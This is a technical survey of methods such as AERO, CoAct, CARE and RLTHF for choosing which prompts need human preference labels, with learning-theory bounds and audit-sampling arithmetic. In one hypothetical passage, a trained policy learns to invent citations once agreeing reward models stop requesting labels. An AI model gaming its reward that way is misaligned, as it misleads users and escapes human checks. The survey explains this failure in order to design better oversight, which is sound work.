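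AERO also chooses pairs differently for the two groups, giving the labeller hard comparisons and the ensemble the easiest ones. In both groups, it first filters out ambiguous pairs, which most heads predict to be close to 50%. For a bought label, a randomly chosen head then picks the first response, and the second is the one whose score difference from the first varies most across the heads. For a machine label, AERO takes the pair on which the ensemble's average prediction is furthest from 50%. Because the heads start from random weights, AERO buys labels for all 1,024 prompts in the first eight rounds before it routes any to the ensemble.

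Singhal and colleagues keep machine labels out of the ensemble's training because the heads would otherwise learn from their own guesses. A wrong machine label can still mislead the policy, but it can make the heads more confident in the mistake only indirectly. If the policy starts to write more responses with the same flaw and none of the heads detects it, those prompts will stay in the low-disagreement group, where no one collects a human label that could expose the flaw.

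### What AERO saved

The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0 scores at the end of training and the number of labels bought. SEA, an earlier method, also mixes bought labels with labels from a reward ensemble, but it doesn't use disagreement to decide which prompts get which kind of label.

| Starting model | AERO | SEA | COPO | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (1.5B) | 15.3%, 31,500 labels | 14.2%, 45,300 | 12.5%, 64,000 | 12.9%, 64,000 |
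| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 11.7%, 27,300 labels | 11.5%, 45,300 | 11.1%, 64,000 | 8.8%, 64,000 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 44.4%, 18,300 labels | 44.4%, 27,300 | 38.9%, 38,400 | 40.5%, 38,400 |

AERO used less than half as many labels as online DPO in every row. Its score was clearly the highest only for Qwen. On the two Llama models, it matched SEA with 33% to 40% fewer labels. The largest model's improvement did not appear on a second test, Arena-Hard, where its style-corrected score was 17.2% after training with AERO and 17.0% before.

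A control experiment on Llama 3.2 tested whether disagreement itself was useful by sending the same share of prompts to the labeller but choosing them at random. AERO had the higher average win rate at every number of labels and was ahead overall in all three pairs of runs. This is better evidence for a disagreement rule than most experiments on choosing prompts provide, because the two versions differed only in how they chose prompts and got their extra labels from the same source.

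The automatic threshold seems to result in more labelling than necessary. When Singhal and colleagues sent a fixed 15% of prompts, those with the highest vote entropy, for labelling, the final win rate was 66.2% with 10,400 labels. With the automatic threshold, AERO reached about 64% with 27,000 labels, and a fixed 65% of prompts gave 66.8% with 39,800. They ran each fixed share only once, so the small differences in win rate mean little, but the 15% share used far fewer labels.

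In a separate check, Singhal and colleagues asked the labeller about 6,381 pairs that the ensemble had labelled. The labeller agreed with the ensemble on 76.4% of them, so nearly one machine label in four was wrong, even though these were the pairs on which the ensemble was most confident.

All of these results come from a simulated labeller that always gives the same answer to the same comparison. The same labeller also judged the win rates. Human labellers may still face close comparisons after filtering, because the filter removes pairs that the heads score as ambiguous, and people may find different pairs ambiguous.

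Over three runs on Llama 3.2, AERO requested 82,000 labels and used about 160 GPU-hours, while online DPO requested 192,000 labels and used 67 GPU-hours. If human labels worked as well, the extra computing would be easy to justify, because at five minutes per comparison each extra GPU-hour would save about 100 hours of human work.

### Checking some of the answers that agree

*COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) routes prompts by how much the policy's own responses agree, without a reward ensemble. It applies this method to mathematics and physics problems with a definite final answer. The policy writes eight responses to each problem. A response with the most common answer is labelled as preferred, and one with the least common answer as rejected. The pair counts as reliable if at least four of the eight responses (five for physics) give the same answer.

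In each round, CoAct sends 300 pairs to a labeller. Half are the pairs with the lowest agreement share. The other half come from the reliable group, to catch shared errors. To choose these, CoAct compares the policy's internal representation of each problem with those of problems whose majority answer the labeller has already confirmed, and picks the problems furthest from any of them. The other reliable pairs keep their machine labels. The policy also writes new problems modelled on the confirmed ones and labels them by majority.

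With Llama 3 (8B) on school mathematics, 83% of the pairs that this distance check selected had the wrong label, compared with 70% when selecting the pairs with the lowest agreement within the same reliable group, and far less with random selection. Errors that agreement misses can therefore be detected in other ways, at least in problems with a checkable answer. But the check needs verified labels to measure distances from, and it would miss an error that the sampled responses share if the problem looks familiar.

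After four rounds and 1,200 bought labels, CoAct had the highest accuracy in every setting. The table shows the mathematics results.

| Problems and model | Before training | Random labels | Best other active rule | CoAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School, Llama 3 (8B) | 23.5% | 34.6% | 39.4% | 43.6% |
| Competition, Llama 3 (8B) | 4.6% | 12.1% | 13.1% | 14.5% |
| School, Qwen3 (4B) | 88.4% | 93.6% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
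| Competition, Qwen3 (4B) | 69.2% | 70.9% | 70.5% | 75.7% |

The comparison isn't quite even, because the other methods trained only on labels from the labeller. When Xu, Parmar and colleagues removed CoAct's machine labels and new problems, its accuracy on school mathematics with Llama 3 fell from 43.6% to 36.4%, below all three of the other active rules. Restoring the machine labels alone brought it to 41.2%. The gain seems to come mostly from using the remaining problems rather than from choosing better which ones to send to the labeller.

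Machine labels were less useful when the policy was usually wrong. On competition mathematics, Llama 3 started below 5%, and after one round CoAct reached 8.5% while random labels reached 11.4%. The labeller in all these runs was GPT-5, which was given the correct answers, so the study doesn't show how well human labellers would do.

Xu, Parmar and colleagues also give a formula for the value of imperfect labels. If a fraction ε of the machine labels is wrong, N of them are worth

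N (1 − 2ε)²

correct labels. At AERO's error rate of 23.6%, each machine label would be worth 0.28 of a bought one, so a thousand free labels would replace about 280. The theorem goes on to say how much closer to the best policy the mixture gets, but the proof only compares two upper bounds, which doesn't establish the size of the improvement. It also assumes that every machine label has the same independent chance of being wrong. Shared errors break that assumption because they recur on similar prompts.

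### How a shared error grows

Suppose a policy answers "Zuma" to the question about the South African president 60% of the time and "Ramaphosa" 40% of the time. A person comparing the two answers could choose the correct one. If the majority answer becomes the label instead, training rewards "Zuma", and the policy may give that answer 75% of the time in the next round. The agreement share has risen, so a routing rule is less likely to send the prompt to a person. Once every sampled answer is "Zuma", there is no correct answer left to compare it with. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this feedback loop and finds that wrong majorities become much more common as problems get harder.

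More samples don't help here either. With 500 samples from the 60–40 policy, the chance of labelling "Zuma" as correct is above 99.99%, according to a bound in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, observed the loop in practice. They trained models on about 17,400 mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, using the majority answer among eight responses as the answer key. Accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply. The majority answers had been getting less accurate before the fall. Training stayed stable when the researchers used the true answers to remove every problem with a wrong majority, so the wrong labels caused the collapse.

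The study is about correctness rather than preference. A program could check every final answer, and each true label was the answer itself, not a choice between two responses.

Wang and colleagues also asked which problems most need a true label. The training method compares each response's reward with the average for its group of eight and divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, sets how hard training pushes towards or away from the response. Their measure is the distance between the advantages under the true answer, A, and those under the majority answer, Ã:

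corrective advantage gap = √(Σ (A_i − Ã_i)²)

A true label is most useful when the policy can already produce the right answer but usually produces a wrong one. Suppose five of eight responses give the same wrong answer, two give the right one and one gives a different wrong one. The two right responses each have an advantage of −1.29 if the majority answer is used as the label, and +1.73 if the true answer is used. The gap between the two sets of advantages, taken over all eight responses, is 5.3, close to the maximum of 5.7. If none of the eight is right, the true answer gives every response an advantage of zero, and the gap is 2.8. If the majority is right, the gap is zero.

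Calculating the gap requires the true answer, so their method, CARE, trains two small classifiers to make predictions from the model's internal representations, the lengths of the responses and the spread of answers. The first classifier finds the problems whose majority answer is most likely to be right, usually 25% of each batch, and these keep their machine labels. The second predicts the gap for the rest, and the problems with the largest predicted gaps get true labels. CARE discards the remaining problems.

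The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests. The three middle methods bought true labels for 20% of the problems.

| Qwen3 model | Majority labels only | Random 20% | Highest-entropy 20% | CARE | All true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 23.2% | 22.9% | 22.5% | 25.7% | 26.7% |
| 4B | 32.0% | 32.2% | 31.5% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
| 8B | 36.5% | 35.5% | 36.9% | 43.6% | 44.6% |

Using true labels for the problems where the sampled answers disagreed most did no better than using no true labels, except for a gain of less than half a point on the largest model. The other 80% of the problems kept their majority labels, including wrong labels that most responses agreed on. When Wang and colleagues discarded that 80%, both the random and the high-entropy versions improved. Labelling the remaining problems by machine can therefore be worse than discarding them, and much of CARE's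 advantage probably comes from discarding more than half of the problems.

### When wrong labels cancel out

Other experiments suggest that wrong majority labels are much less harmful. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, point out that training adds up the gradients from a batch of prompts before it updates the model. With batches of ordinary size, more than 99% of the change in how the model responds to a prompt comes from the other prompts' gradients. Wrong labels therefore matter mainly if the errors on many prompts push the model in a common direction. Otherwise, their combined effect shrinks relative to the correct signal in proportion to 1/√B, where B is the number of prompts in the batch, so quadrupling the batch size halves it.

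Wilson and colleagues measured the gradients from majority answers and from true answers on five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. When averaged over enough prompts, the two gradients pointed in the same direction to within the margin of error. In one batch, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer, but the update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them because the gradients from the other problems outweighed those from the wrong labels.

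They then deliberately corrupted the true labels. Reversing up to 30% of the rewards at random left the direction of training unchanged, but reversing the same fraction systematically, by choosing the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones, ruined it.

The collapse that Wang and colleagues saw may be consistent with this. They used batches of 64 problems, not 256, and went through the whole set twice, for about 540 batches. Wilson and colleagues found no common direction in the errors of Qwen3 (4B) at the start or after 10 and 20 steps, but small errors could add up over a longer run. Wilson and colleagues also expect trouble when training returns to the same prompts, and in their experiments training on true answers still gave better final results.

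Errors are more likely to lean the same way in preference labels than in mathematics answers, because a reward model that has learned to favour long or confident responses makes that mistake on every kind of prompt. Wilson and colleagues found that a learned reward model's gradients fell measurably short of those from true answers. Of AERO's machine labels, 24% were wrong, but it also matters whether those errors leaned the same way, which Singhal and colleagues didn't report.

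### Starting with labels from an outside model

Another approach has a separate language model label everything first and then looks for the labels that people should correct. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, used GPT-4o for this on two public datasets, one of helpful and harmless dialogue and one of Reddit summaries. They trained a reward model on GPT-4o's labels and calculated

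margin = r(response GPT-4o preferred) − r(response GPT-4o rejected)

A large positive margin means the reward model learned a pattern that supports the label, so the label stays. A strongly negative margin means the label contradicts the pattern in GPT-4o's other labels, and the method reverses it without human review. People label the pairs with margins just above that range, where the reward model disagrees with GPT-4o less strongly or has learned no clear pattern. The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the machine labels with large margins, and then the cycle repeats.

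With human labels on 6% of the dialogue pairs, the reward model reached 89.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for GPT-4o. With human labels on 7% of the summary pairs, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. A policy trained on the resulting dialogue labels beat the starting model 58.1% of the time. The win rate was 52.5% after training on GPT-4o's labels plus the same number of randomly placed human labels, and 55.7% after training on human labels alone. The gain in accuracy depended on the human labels, since five rounds of the same procedure without them left accuracy at about 75%.

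However, some of these "human" labels were the reverse of what people had chosen. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues first trained a reward model on the original labels, then reversed those that contradicted its predictions, which were 25% of the dialogue labels and 20% of the summary labels. They did this because both datasets contain many mistakes, and policies trained on the altered labels did score better with an automated judge. But the reversals also removed the choices that are hardest for a reward model to predict, so the procedure would probably need more human labels to match people's actual choices.

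RLTHF is good at finding labels where GPT-4o departed from its usual pattern, but poor at finding mistakes that GPT-4o makes every time. If GPT-4o always prefers the more confident of two answers, the reward model will learn to do the same, and those labels will have large positive margins. The only protection is a spot check, in which people review fewer than 0.1% of the pairs, taken from the region with the largest margins.

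*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses human labels to decide how far to trust a machine judge. It measures the judge's confidence by agreement among simulated annotators. The judge model compares the same two responses five times, each time with a different person's choices on five other pairs in its prompt. Its confidence is the average probability it gives to the winning response. If that is too low, the pair goes to a stronger model, and if the strongest model isn't confident either, the pair gets no machine label. With GPT-4 Turbo, this confidence measure separated right from wrong judgements with an AUROC of 0.723, compared with 0.642 for the probability from a single prompt. Randomly assigned choices in the examples still gave 0.705, so most of the gain came from varying the prompt, not from imitating different people.

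The confidence threshold is set using 500 pairs that people have labelled. The procedure starts with a very strict threshold and lowers it step by step, each time calculating an upper confidence limit on how often the judge disagrees with people. It stops before the limit exceeds the target. Suppose the target is 10% and 300 of the 500 pairs pass a threshold. If the judge disagrees with people on 20 of them, the upper limit at 90% confidence is about 9%, and the threshold is acceptable. If it disagrees on 24, the observed rate is 8% but the limit is just over 10%, so the threshold is too low.

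On Reddit summaries with a target of 90% agreement, the method judged 55.7% of the pairs and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random trials. GPT-4 Turbo never met the target when it judged every pair. Sending the remaining pairs to people would therefore save a little over half of the human labels.

The methods differ in what they promise as well as in their signals:

| Method | What marks an item for a true label | What its guarantee covers |
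|---|---|---|
| AERO | A split vote in the reward ensemble | None |
| CoAct | Low agreement, or distance from confirmed problems | The value of machine labels whose errors are independent |
| CARE | The predicted effect of correcting the majority answer | None for its predictions |
| RLTHF | A low margin in a reward model trained on machine labels | None |
| Trust or Escalate | Low average confidence across simulated annotators | The rate of agreement with most people on accepted pairs |

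Only the guarantee in *Trust or Escalate* can detect a shared error, because the calibration compares the judge's confident answers with people's. The guarantee applies to the average over all accepted pairs, so the judge could still be wrong about every pair on a rare subject. It also holds only for pairs like those in the calibration set. Jung and colleagues designed the method for evaluation, where the responses stay fixed. During training the policy's responses change, so the threshold would need fresh human labels to remain valid.

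### Safeguards with some evidence behind them

Refusing to label weak majorities removes many errors. *RESTRAIN* (2025) found that, in a Qwen model trained on mathematics, the majority answer's chance of being right fell almost linearly as fewer samples supported it. Weak majorities can also do more damage per response, because each response that gives the majority answer has an advantage of √((1 − f)/f), where f is the fraction of responses that give it. The advantage is 1.73 when a quarter agree and 0.58 when three-quarters do. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) therefore withholds the positive label unless one answer is both common and well ahead of the next. Withholding labels this way doesn't help when nearly every sample repeats the same wrong answer.

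Evidence from outside the model can correct a wrong majority answer. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* gives verified answers more weight in the vote, which can change which answer wins. This approach suits calculations and some factual questions, but no tool can verify which of two poems people will prefer.

Singhal and colleagues tried adding a step to AERO that sends the ensemble's less confident pairs to the labeller. On Llama 3.2, the policy did slightly worse, even though it used about 38,000 labels instead of 27,000. They didn't test what happens if the ensemble trains on its own labels, so only their argument supports keeping those labels out of its training. There is better evidence that CoAct's distance check finds wrong labels, but no experiment removed the check to measure its effect on final accuracy.

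## Deciding how many human labels are needed

Learning theory identifies the factors that determine how many human labels a project needs, but its formulas are too loose to give a usable number. It is more useful to have people check a random sample of the prompts that weren't selected for human labeling, because this measures how many mistakes the selection rule misses.

### The disagreement coefficient

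Hanneke (2011), in *Rates of convergence in active learning*, describes a learner that keeps every model consistent with the labels so far. It goes through the items one at a time and asks for a label only when two of the remaining models disagree about the item. The number of labels it needs depends on the disagreement coefficient:

θ = the largest value of P(r) / r, over all r > 0

P(r) is the share of items on which at least two models disagree, counting only models that differ from the correct one on at most a fraction r of the items.

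In the game of high–low, each model is a guess at the hidden number. Guesses within 0.01 of the number disagree only about questions within 0.01 of it on either side. These make up 2% of the range, so θ is 2. The learner then needs about

θ d log(1/ε)

labels to reach an error rate of ε, where d measures how flexible the models are and is 1 for this game. Random labels need on the order of 1/ε, as *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) notes. Cutting the error from 1% to 0.1% therefore takes ten times as many random labels, but only half as many again when the learner chooses them.

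The saving is much smaller when one of the answers is rare. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" only inside one narrow interval that covers 1% of the items. A model that puts a tiny interval in the wrong place is still right about nearly every item, and such a model exists for every possible place. For every item, some of these models disagree, and θ is 100. As *Distribution Learning with Valid Outputs Beyond the Worst-Case* (2024) points out, θ can be as large as 1/ε, and the saving then disappears.

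The constants in Hanneke's theorem are also large. For high–low, the theorem guarantees with 95% confidence that the error is below 12% after 1,000 labels, but ten questions that each halve the remaining range give a much lower error. The theorem is useful for understanding how the number of labels grows, but a project that used it to set a budget would buy far too many labels.

### Noisy answers and close calls

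Human preferences are noisy, so a single label can't rule out a model. Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, give a bound for this case. Their learner assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and it asks for a label only when

√(zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z) > Γ

The left side is a pair's uncertainty, computed from its features and the earlier labels as in Das and colleagues' method, and Γ is a threshold. After roughly d/Γ² labels, no pair's uncertainty exceeds Γ.

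The threshold has to be low enough that a skipped pair can't hide a wrong choice. This depends on Δ, the smallest gap in reward between the best response to a prompt and any worse one. Setting Γ to about Δ/√d is enough, which gives a total of about

d² / Δ²

labels, ignoring constants and logarithms. The total doesn't depend on the number of prompts, so it is the same for ten thousand prompts as for ten million.

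With 10 features and a smallest gap of 0.5, the formula gives 400 labels. If the second-best response to even one prompt is only 0.01 worse than the best, the formula gives a million. The learner also has to know Δ in advance or try several values. An earlier method, from *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023), does not need Δ because it asks for a label only when plausible models disagree about which response is best. Its bound has the same d²/Δ² form but replaces the number of features with a more general measure of complexity. Ji and colleagues point out that this bound also grows with the cube of the number of possible responses, which is a factor of 8,000 for twenty candidates.

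Ji and colleagues also built a practical version on top of DPO. It asks for a label when the two responses have similar implicit rewards and otherwise uses the policy's own choice. It used 32,000 labels instead of 62,000 and averaged 59.0 on six standard tests, compared with 58.7 for ordinary DPO. The whole gain came from one test of truthfulness, and the average on the other five was slightly lower. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the theory does not cover this version.

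A related bound shows what close calls cost. In *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, the same team as in the 2023 preference paper studied a learner that copies an expert whose answers are noisy. The number of questions it asks is at most about

T_ε + R E / ε²

for whichever ε makes the total smallest. T_ε counts the situations in which the expert favours one action over the next by less than ε in probability. R measures how hard it is to predict the expert's answers, and E, the eluder dimension, measures how many times a new situation can still surprise a learner that has done well on all the earlier ones.

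Suppose there are 10,000 comparisons, R is 6.9 (the value for a thousand candidate models) and E is 10. If people are split more evenly than 55–45 on 1,500 comparisons, setting ε to 0.1 gives a bound of 1,500 + 6,900, or 8,400 questions. If they are split more evenly than 60–40 on 3,000, setting ε to 0.2 gives 3,000 + 1,700, or 4,700. Both bounds include a question for every close comparison, although labels are least reliable on those comparisons.

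### An imitator that asks less and less often

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) considers a learner that can never start over, so a mistake can change everything that follows. The learner keeps a set of models of the person it imitates and updates their probabilities whenever the person acts. At each step, it finds the lowest probability that any still-plausible model gives to each action. It takes each action with that probability and asks the person with the remaining probability.

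Suppose one plausible model gives a 70% chance of a short answer and a 30% chance of a long one, and another gives 50% to each. The lower probability is 50% for the short answer and 30% for the long one. These add up to 80%, so the learner asks the person the remaining 20% of the time. If both models gave the same probabilities, the learner would never ask.

One of their theorems limits how often the learner asks:

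expected value of Σ q_t³ ≤ |A| (24/w + 12) / α³

Here q_t is the probability of asking at step t, |A| is the number of possible actions, and w is the probability the learner initially gave the true model. A model is plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of all models that are at least as likely. A smaller α makes more models count as plausible, so the learner is safer and asks more questions.

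Because the sum is finite, the probability of asking has to shrink towards zero, but it can shrink slowly. If it falls as 1/√t, the learner asks once every thousand steps by the millionth step. By then it has asked about 2,000 times, and it never stops completely.

Cohen and colleagues gave the learner about half a million candidate models and tested it on an invented task, recommending restaurants to three fussy clients. Over 20 runs, it asked an average of 487 questions in 32,768 steps, and no client left. About three-eighths of the steps involved a client, so it asked questions on roughly 4% of the real decisions. If all the models start out equally likely, the theorem's limit for this task is above 10⁵⁰.

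### When none of the models is right

All of these savings depend on the true model being among those the learner considers. Ji and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the known features. Cohen and colleagues assume that the set of models includes the person's actual way of acting from the beginning, which they call infeasible in many settings.

A falling rate of label requests is a sign of success only if at least one of the reward models can represent what people want. Suppose people want responses to cite real sources, but none of the reward models can distinguish real sources from invented ones. Training on the labels may lead all of them to give higher scores to responses with more citations. Their scores then agree and the label requests stop, while the policy learns to invent sources.

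Choosing which items to label can also make a wrong model worse. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) shows that selecting data does little harm when the set of models includes the true one, but makes predictions on new data worse when it doesn't. In a simulation in *Optimal Sample Selection Through Uncertainty Estimation and Its Application in Deep Learning* (2023), choosing 1,000 of 201,000 items by uncertainty worked well with a correct model but did worse than choosing at random when the model was badly wrong.

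Label noise has a similar effect on the numbers, because no model can predict every label. Melo and colleagues report that labellers in common preference datasets agree only 60% to 75% of the time. At those rates, the earlier calculation for repeated comparisons implies that 15% to 28% of the labels differ from a shared preference.

Hanneke explains that if the best available model has error rate ν, then for almost any useful set of models, no method can guarantee to approach ν faster than ν/√n, where n is the number of labels. Halving the remaining gap then takes four times as many labels, as it does with random choice, rather than a fixed number of extra ones. Actively choosing which examples to label can still reduce the number of labels needed by a constant factor. Hanneke seems to have become more optimistic since, because *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (2026) cites his 2025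 paper "Agnostic active learning is always better than passive learning", where "agnostic" means that no model has to be perfect.

### A budget for 10,000 prompts

Suppose a project has 10,000 prompts and skips human labeling for those on which at least 80% of the sampled responses agree. On Ding's science questions, 77% of GPT-4.1's entries passed that threshold, and 48% of those were wrong. At those rates, the project would leave 7,700 prompts unlabeled, including about 3,700 on which the model was wrong. These rates come from a test with known answers, so a project with ordinary preference prompts should expect different ones.

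The rule sends 2,300 prompts to human labelers and skips 7,700. About 3,700 of the skipped prompts have a wrong majority answer that no person reviews. At five minutes per label, labeling the 2,300 prompts takes 192 hours, compared with 833 hours for all 10,000.

Labelling a random sample of the skipped prompts can reveal the problem. The table shows what samples of different sizes can establish with 95% confidence.

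| Skipped prompts audited | Margin of error if 48% are wrong | Highest plausible error rate if none are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±10 points | 3% |
| 300 | ±6 points | 1% |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | 0.3% |

Auditing 300 of the skipped prompts takes 25 hours. If the audit finds no errors, probably fewer than 80 of all the skipped prompts are wrong. If it finds 15, the error rate is probably between 3% and 8%, or roughly 200 to 600 prompts. If it finds 144, the team can be fairly sure that between 3,300 and 4,100 are wrong.

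The result also shows whether the rule is worth keeping. In this example, 52% of all the prompts and 48% of the skipped ones are wrong, which means that 65% of the disputed ones are. Labeling disputed prompts therefore finds mistakes only a little more often than labeling prompts at random. If the audit had found that 2% of the skipped prompts were wrong, nearly all further labels should go to the disputed ones.

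A random audit gives little information about rare subjects. If 1% of the skipped prompts concern medicines, an audit of 300 skipped prompts will include about three on medicines. The usual remedy is to divide the prompts into groups and sample from each. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) groups outputs by the model's own confidence, merges groups until each has at least 25 outputs, and audits at least one output from every group.

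Neyman allocation divides an audit among groups to make the overall estimate as precise as possible. It gives each group labels in proportion to N_j S_j, where N_j is the group's size and S_j is the standard deviation of the outcome within it. Suppose 6,700 of the skipped prompts are ordinary and 10% of those are wrong, while the other 1,000 concern medicines and half of those are wrong. The standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.5, so an audit of 300 would include 240 ordinary prompts and 60 about medicines. Dividing the audit by group size alone would give 261 and 39.

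Sixty labels give a margin of 13 points for the rate on medicine prompts. If the project needs a margin of 6 points, it needs about 270 labels on those prompts. Formulas that allocate labels to estimate the overall rate don't account for this, because they give an error about medicines the same weight as any other error.

### Giving every prompt some chance of a label

After the audit, the project has labels on all 2,300 disputed prompts and on 300 of the 7,700 skipped ones. Among the labelled prompts, 1,648 of 2,600 are wrong, or 63%. This is higher than the true rate of 52% across all 10,000 prompts because the project chose the disputed prompts for being difficult.

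Weighting each label by the inverse of its chance of selection corrects this. If π_i is the chance that prompt i gets a label, and y_i is 1 if its majority answer is wrong and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

(1/N) Σ y_i / π_i

where the sum runs over the labelled prompts and N is the number of prompts in the whole pool. The disputed prompts were certain to get a label, so each has a weight of 1. Each skipped prompt had a 300/7,700 chance, or 3.9%, so its weight is 25.7. The 144 errors in the audit then stand for about 3,700, and the estimate is (1,504 + 3,700)/10,000, or 52%.

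The estimate is unbiased because a prompt with a 3.9% chance of being labeled counts 25.7 times when it is labeled, which makes up for the 96.1% of the time it is not. This works for any selection rule, even a bad one, as long as every prompt's chance is known and above zero. If a rule never labels high-agreement prompts, weighting cannot make up for the missing labels.

Very small chances of selection can also make the estimate jump. A prompt with a 0.1% chance of selection adds 1,000 errors to the estimate if it is selected and turns out to be wrong. A minimum chance of a few per cent avoids such jumps.

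Machine labels can make the audit more precise. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses an estimate that starts with a machine's prediction m_i for every item and corrects it wherever a person has given a label:

(1/N) [Σ m_i + Σ (y_i − m_i) / π_i]

The first sum covers all the items, and the second covers only those with human labels. Statisticians call this a doubly robust estimate. If the machine's predictions are poor, the second sum corrects them on average, so the estimate stays unbiased but becomes less precise.

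The number of human labels that machine labels can replace depends on R², the share of the variation in human labels that the machine's predictions explain. Suppose a project needs the precision of 200 human labels. With an R² of 0.7 and 2,000 machine labels, Kim calculates that 65 human labels are enough. Adding more machine labels can't lower that number below 200 × (1 − R²), which is 60 here. If R² is 0, machine labels don't reduce the number of human labels needed.

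By the same formula, auditing 300 of the 7,700 skipped prompts would give the precision of about 920 ordinary labels if R² were 0.7, but only about 330 if R² were 0.1. For skipped prompts, R² may well be closer to 0.1, because the machine judge has to predict which of the answers the samples agree on people will reject, and it can't do this if it shares the policy's errors.

All of these margins are valid only if the project fixes the audit size in advance. Someone who checks the result after every label and stops when it looks good will often stop too early. An anytime-valid interval allows repeated checks but is wider. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) applies such intervals to human-audited machine labels, including preferences from the public site Chatbot Arena, and compares audits of about 500, 1,000 and 1,500 labels.

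### When the labellers disagree

An audit of preference labels has to allow for disagreement between people. If two people agree 70% of the time, which is in the middle of the range Melo and colleagues give, each label has about an 18% chance of differing from the majority preference. A machine that always chose the response most people prefer would therefore appear wrong on about 55 of 300 audited prompts. An audit with no errors is realistic only for prompts with a checkable answer.

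The project can measure this by having a second person label some of the audited prompts. If the machine's labels differ from a person's on 30% of them, and two people's labels also differ on 30%, the machine is about as reliable as another labeller. If two people's labels differ on only 10%, most of the machine's disagreements are probably mistakes. With 100 prompts labelled twice, the rate of agreement between people has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

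Repeat labels also make individual judgements more reliable. If labellers make independent errors and each label has an 18% chance of being wrong, the majority of three labels has a 9% chance of being wrong and the majority of five a 4% chance. When labellers have different tastes, their votes may split 3–2 however carefully they read, and the split is then more useful than the majority vote.

For training a model, though, it is usually better to spread labels over more prompts than to repeat them on the same prompt. By the formula given earlier for the value of imperfect labels, N(1 − 2ε)², one label with an 18% error rate is worth 0.40 of a perfect one. Three such labels on three prompts are worth 1.2, while the majority vote of three labels on one prompt is worth 0.68. Repeats are worth collecting where a single wrong judgement would matter, or where the project needs to know whether people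 disagree.

### What disagreement leaves out

A rule based on disagreement doesn't account for the consequences of a wrong answer. It assigns a label when a policy's samples are split between two film recommendations, but not when every sample gives the same slightly wrong dose of a medicine.

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) addresses a similar problem in robotics. It trains a robot to ask a person to take over when a situation is novel or risky. It detects novelty from the variance between the actions that several policies propose, and it treats a situation as risky when the robot has a low estimated chance of completing its task. For example, moving a fork close to someone's mouth may be familiar, so the policies agree about what to do, but there is very little room for error.

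The person states a budget α, the fraction of steps on which the robot may ask for help. The method sets each threshold so that a fraction α of the situations seen so far exceeds it. With a budget of 10%, the robot asks for help in the most novel 10% of situations and the riskiest 10%. It could therefore ask in 10% to 20% of situations overall, depending on how much the two groups overlap.

In one study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while doing a concentration task. Robot performance was 80% higher than with the next best method, and the people did 58% better. The sample was small, and the method relies on a program that detects whether the robot has reached its goal, which language models answering open questions don't have. A project could instead decide in advance which subjects to treat as risky.

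Policies can make the same error on an unfamiliar prompt, so they may agree even when the prompt is new. Measuring the prompt's distance from earlier prompts, as Melo and colleagues' method does, is a useful second test of novelty.

A label is also wasted if it can't change the outcome. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, rank answers for human review by

chance of being wrong × ease of correction × impact / cost of review

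The test used 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong. With enough time to review 144 answers, the paper's ranking and a ranking by risk alone found almost the same number of errors. But about 102 of the errors found with the paper's ranking could be corrected from the available evidence, compared with 43 for risk alone.

The ranking found nearly all the wrong numbers, which are easy to correct, but none of the answers that overstated how widely a finding applied. When Park and colleagues weighted the remaining errors by severity, their ranking did worse than ranking by risk alone. They also chose the scores for ease of correction and impact themselves, and they simulated the reviewers.

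In preference labelling, how easy an error is to correct depends on the responses available. If all eight responses to a prompt give the same wrong dose, a person or a second model has to provide a better answer before anyone compares responses.

Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, measure directly whether a human judgement would change the outcome. Their example is peer review, where a language model scores ten aspects of a paper, such as originality and clarity, and people can check only a few. Under a linear model, the value of a human score on aspect j is

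β_j² × variance of the human score that the model's scores don't explain

where β_j measures how much that unexplained part affects the final decision. If the model always scores clarity one point too high, there is nothing to gain from asking people about clarity, because subtracting a point corrects it. If the unexplained variance is 4 but β is 0.1, the value is 0.04. An aspect with a variance of 1 and a β of 0.5 has a value of 0.25, so it comes first although the model predicts it better.

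On up to 3,408 conference submissions, human scores for three aspects chosen this way predicted the average review score almost as well as human scores for all ten. Choosing aspects by the gap between human and machine scores, or by importance alone, did substantially worse. A language model extracted the "human" scores from the published reviews, so the results would probably be worse if people scored each aspect separately.

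### How much careful allocation saves

Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, combine importance, uncertainty and cost in one rule for dividing labels between groups:

labels for group q ∝ √(w_q A_q / c_q)

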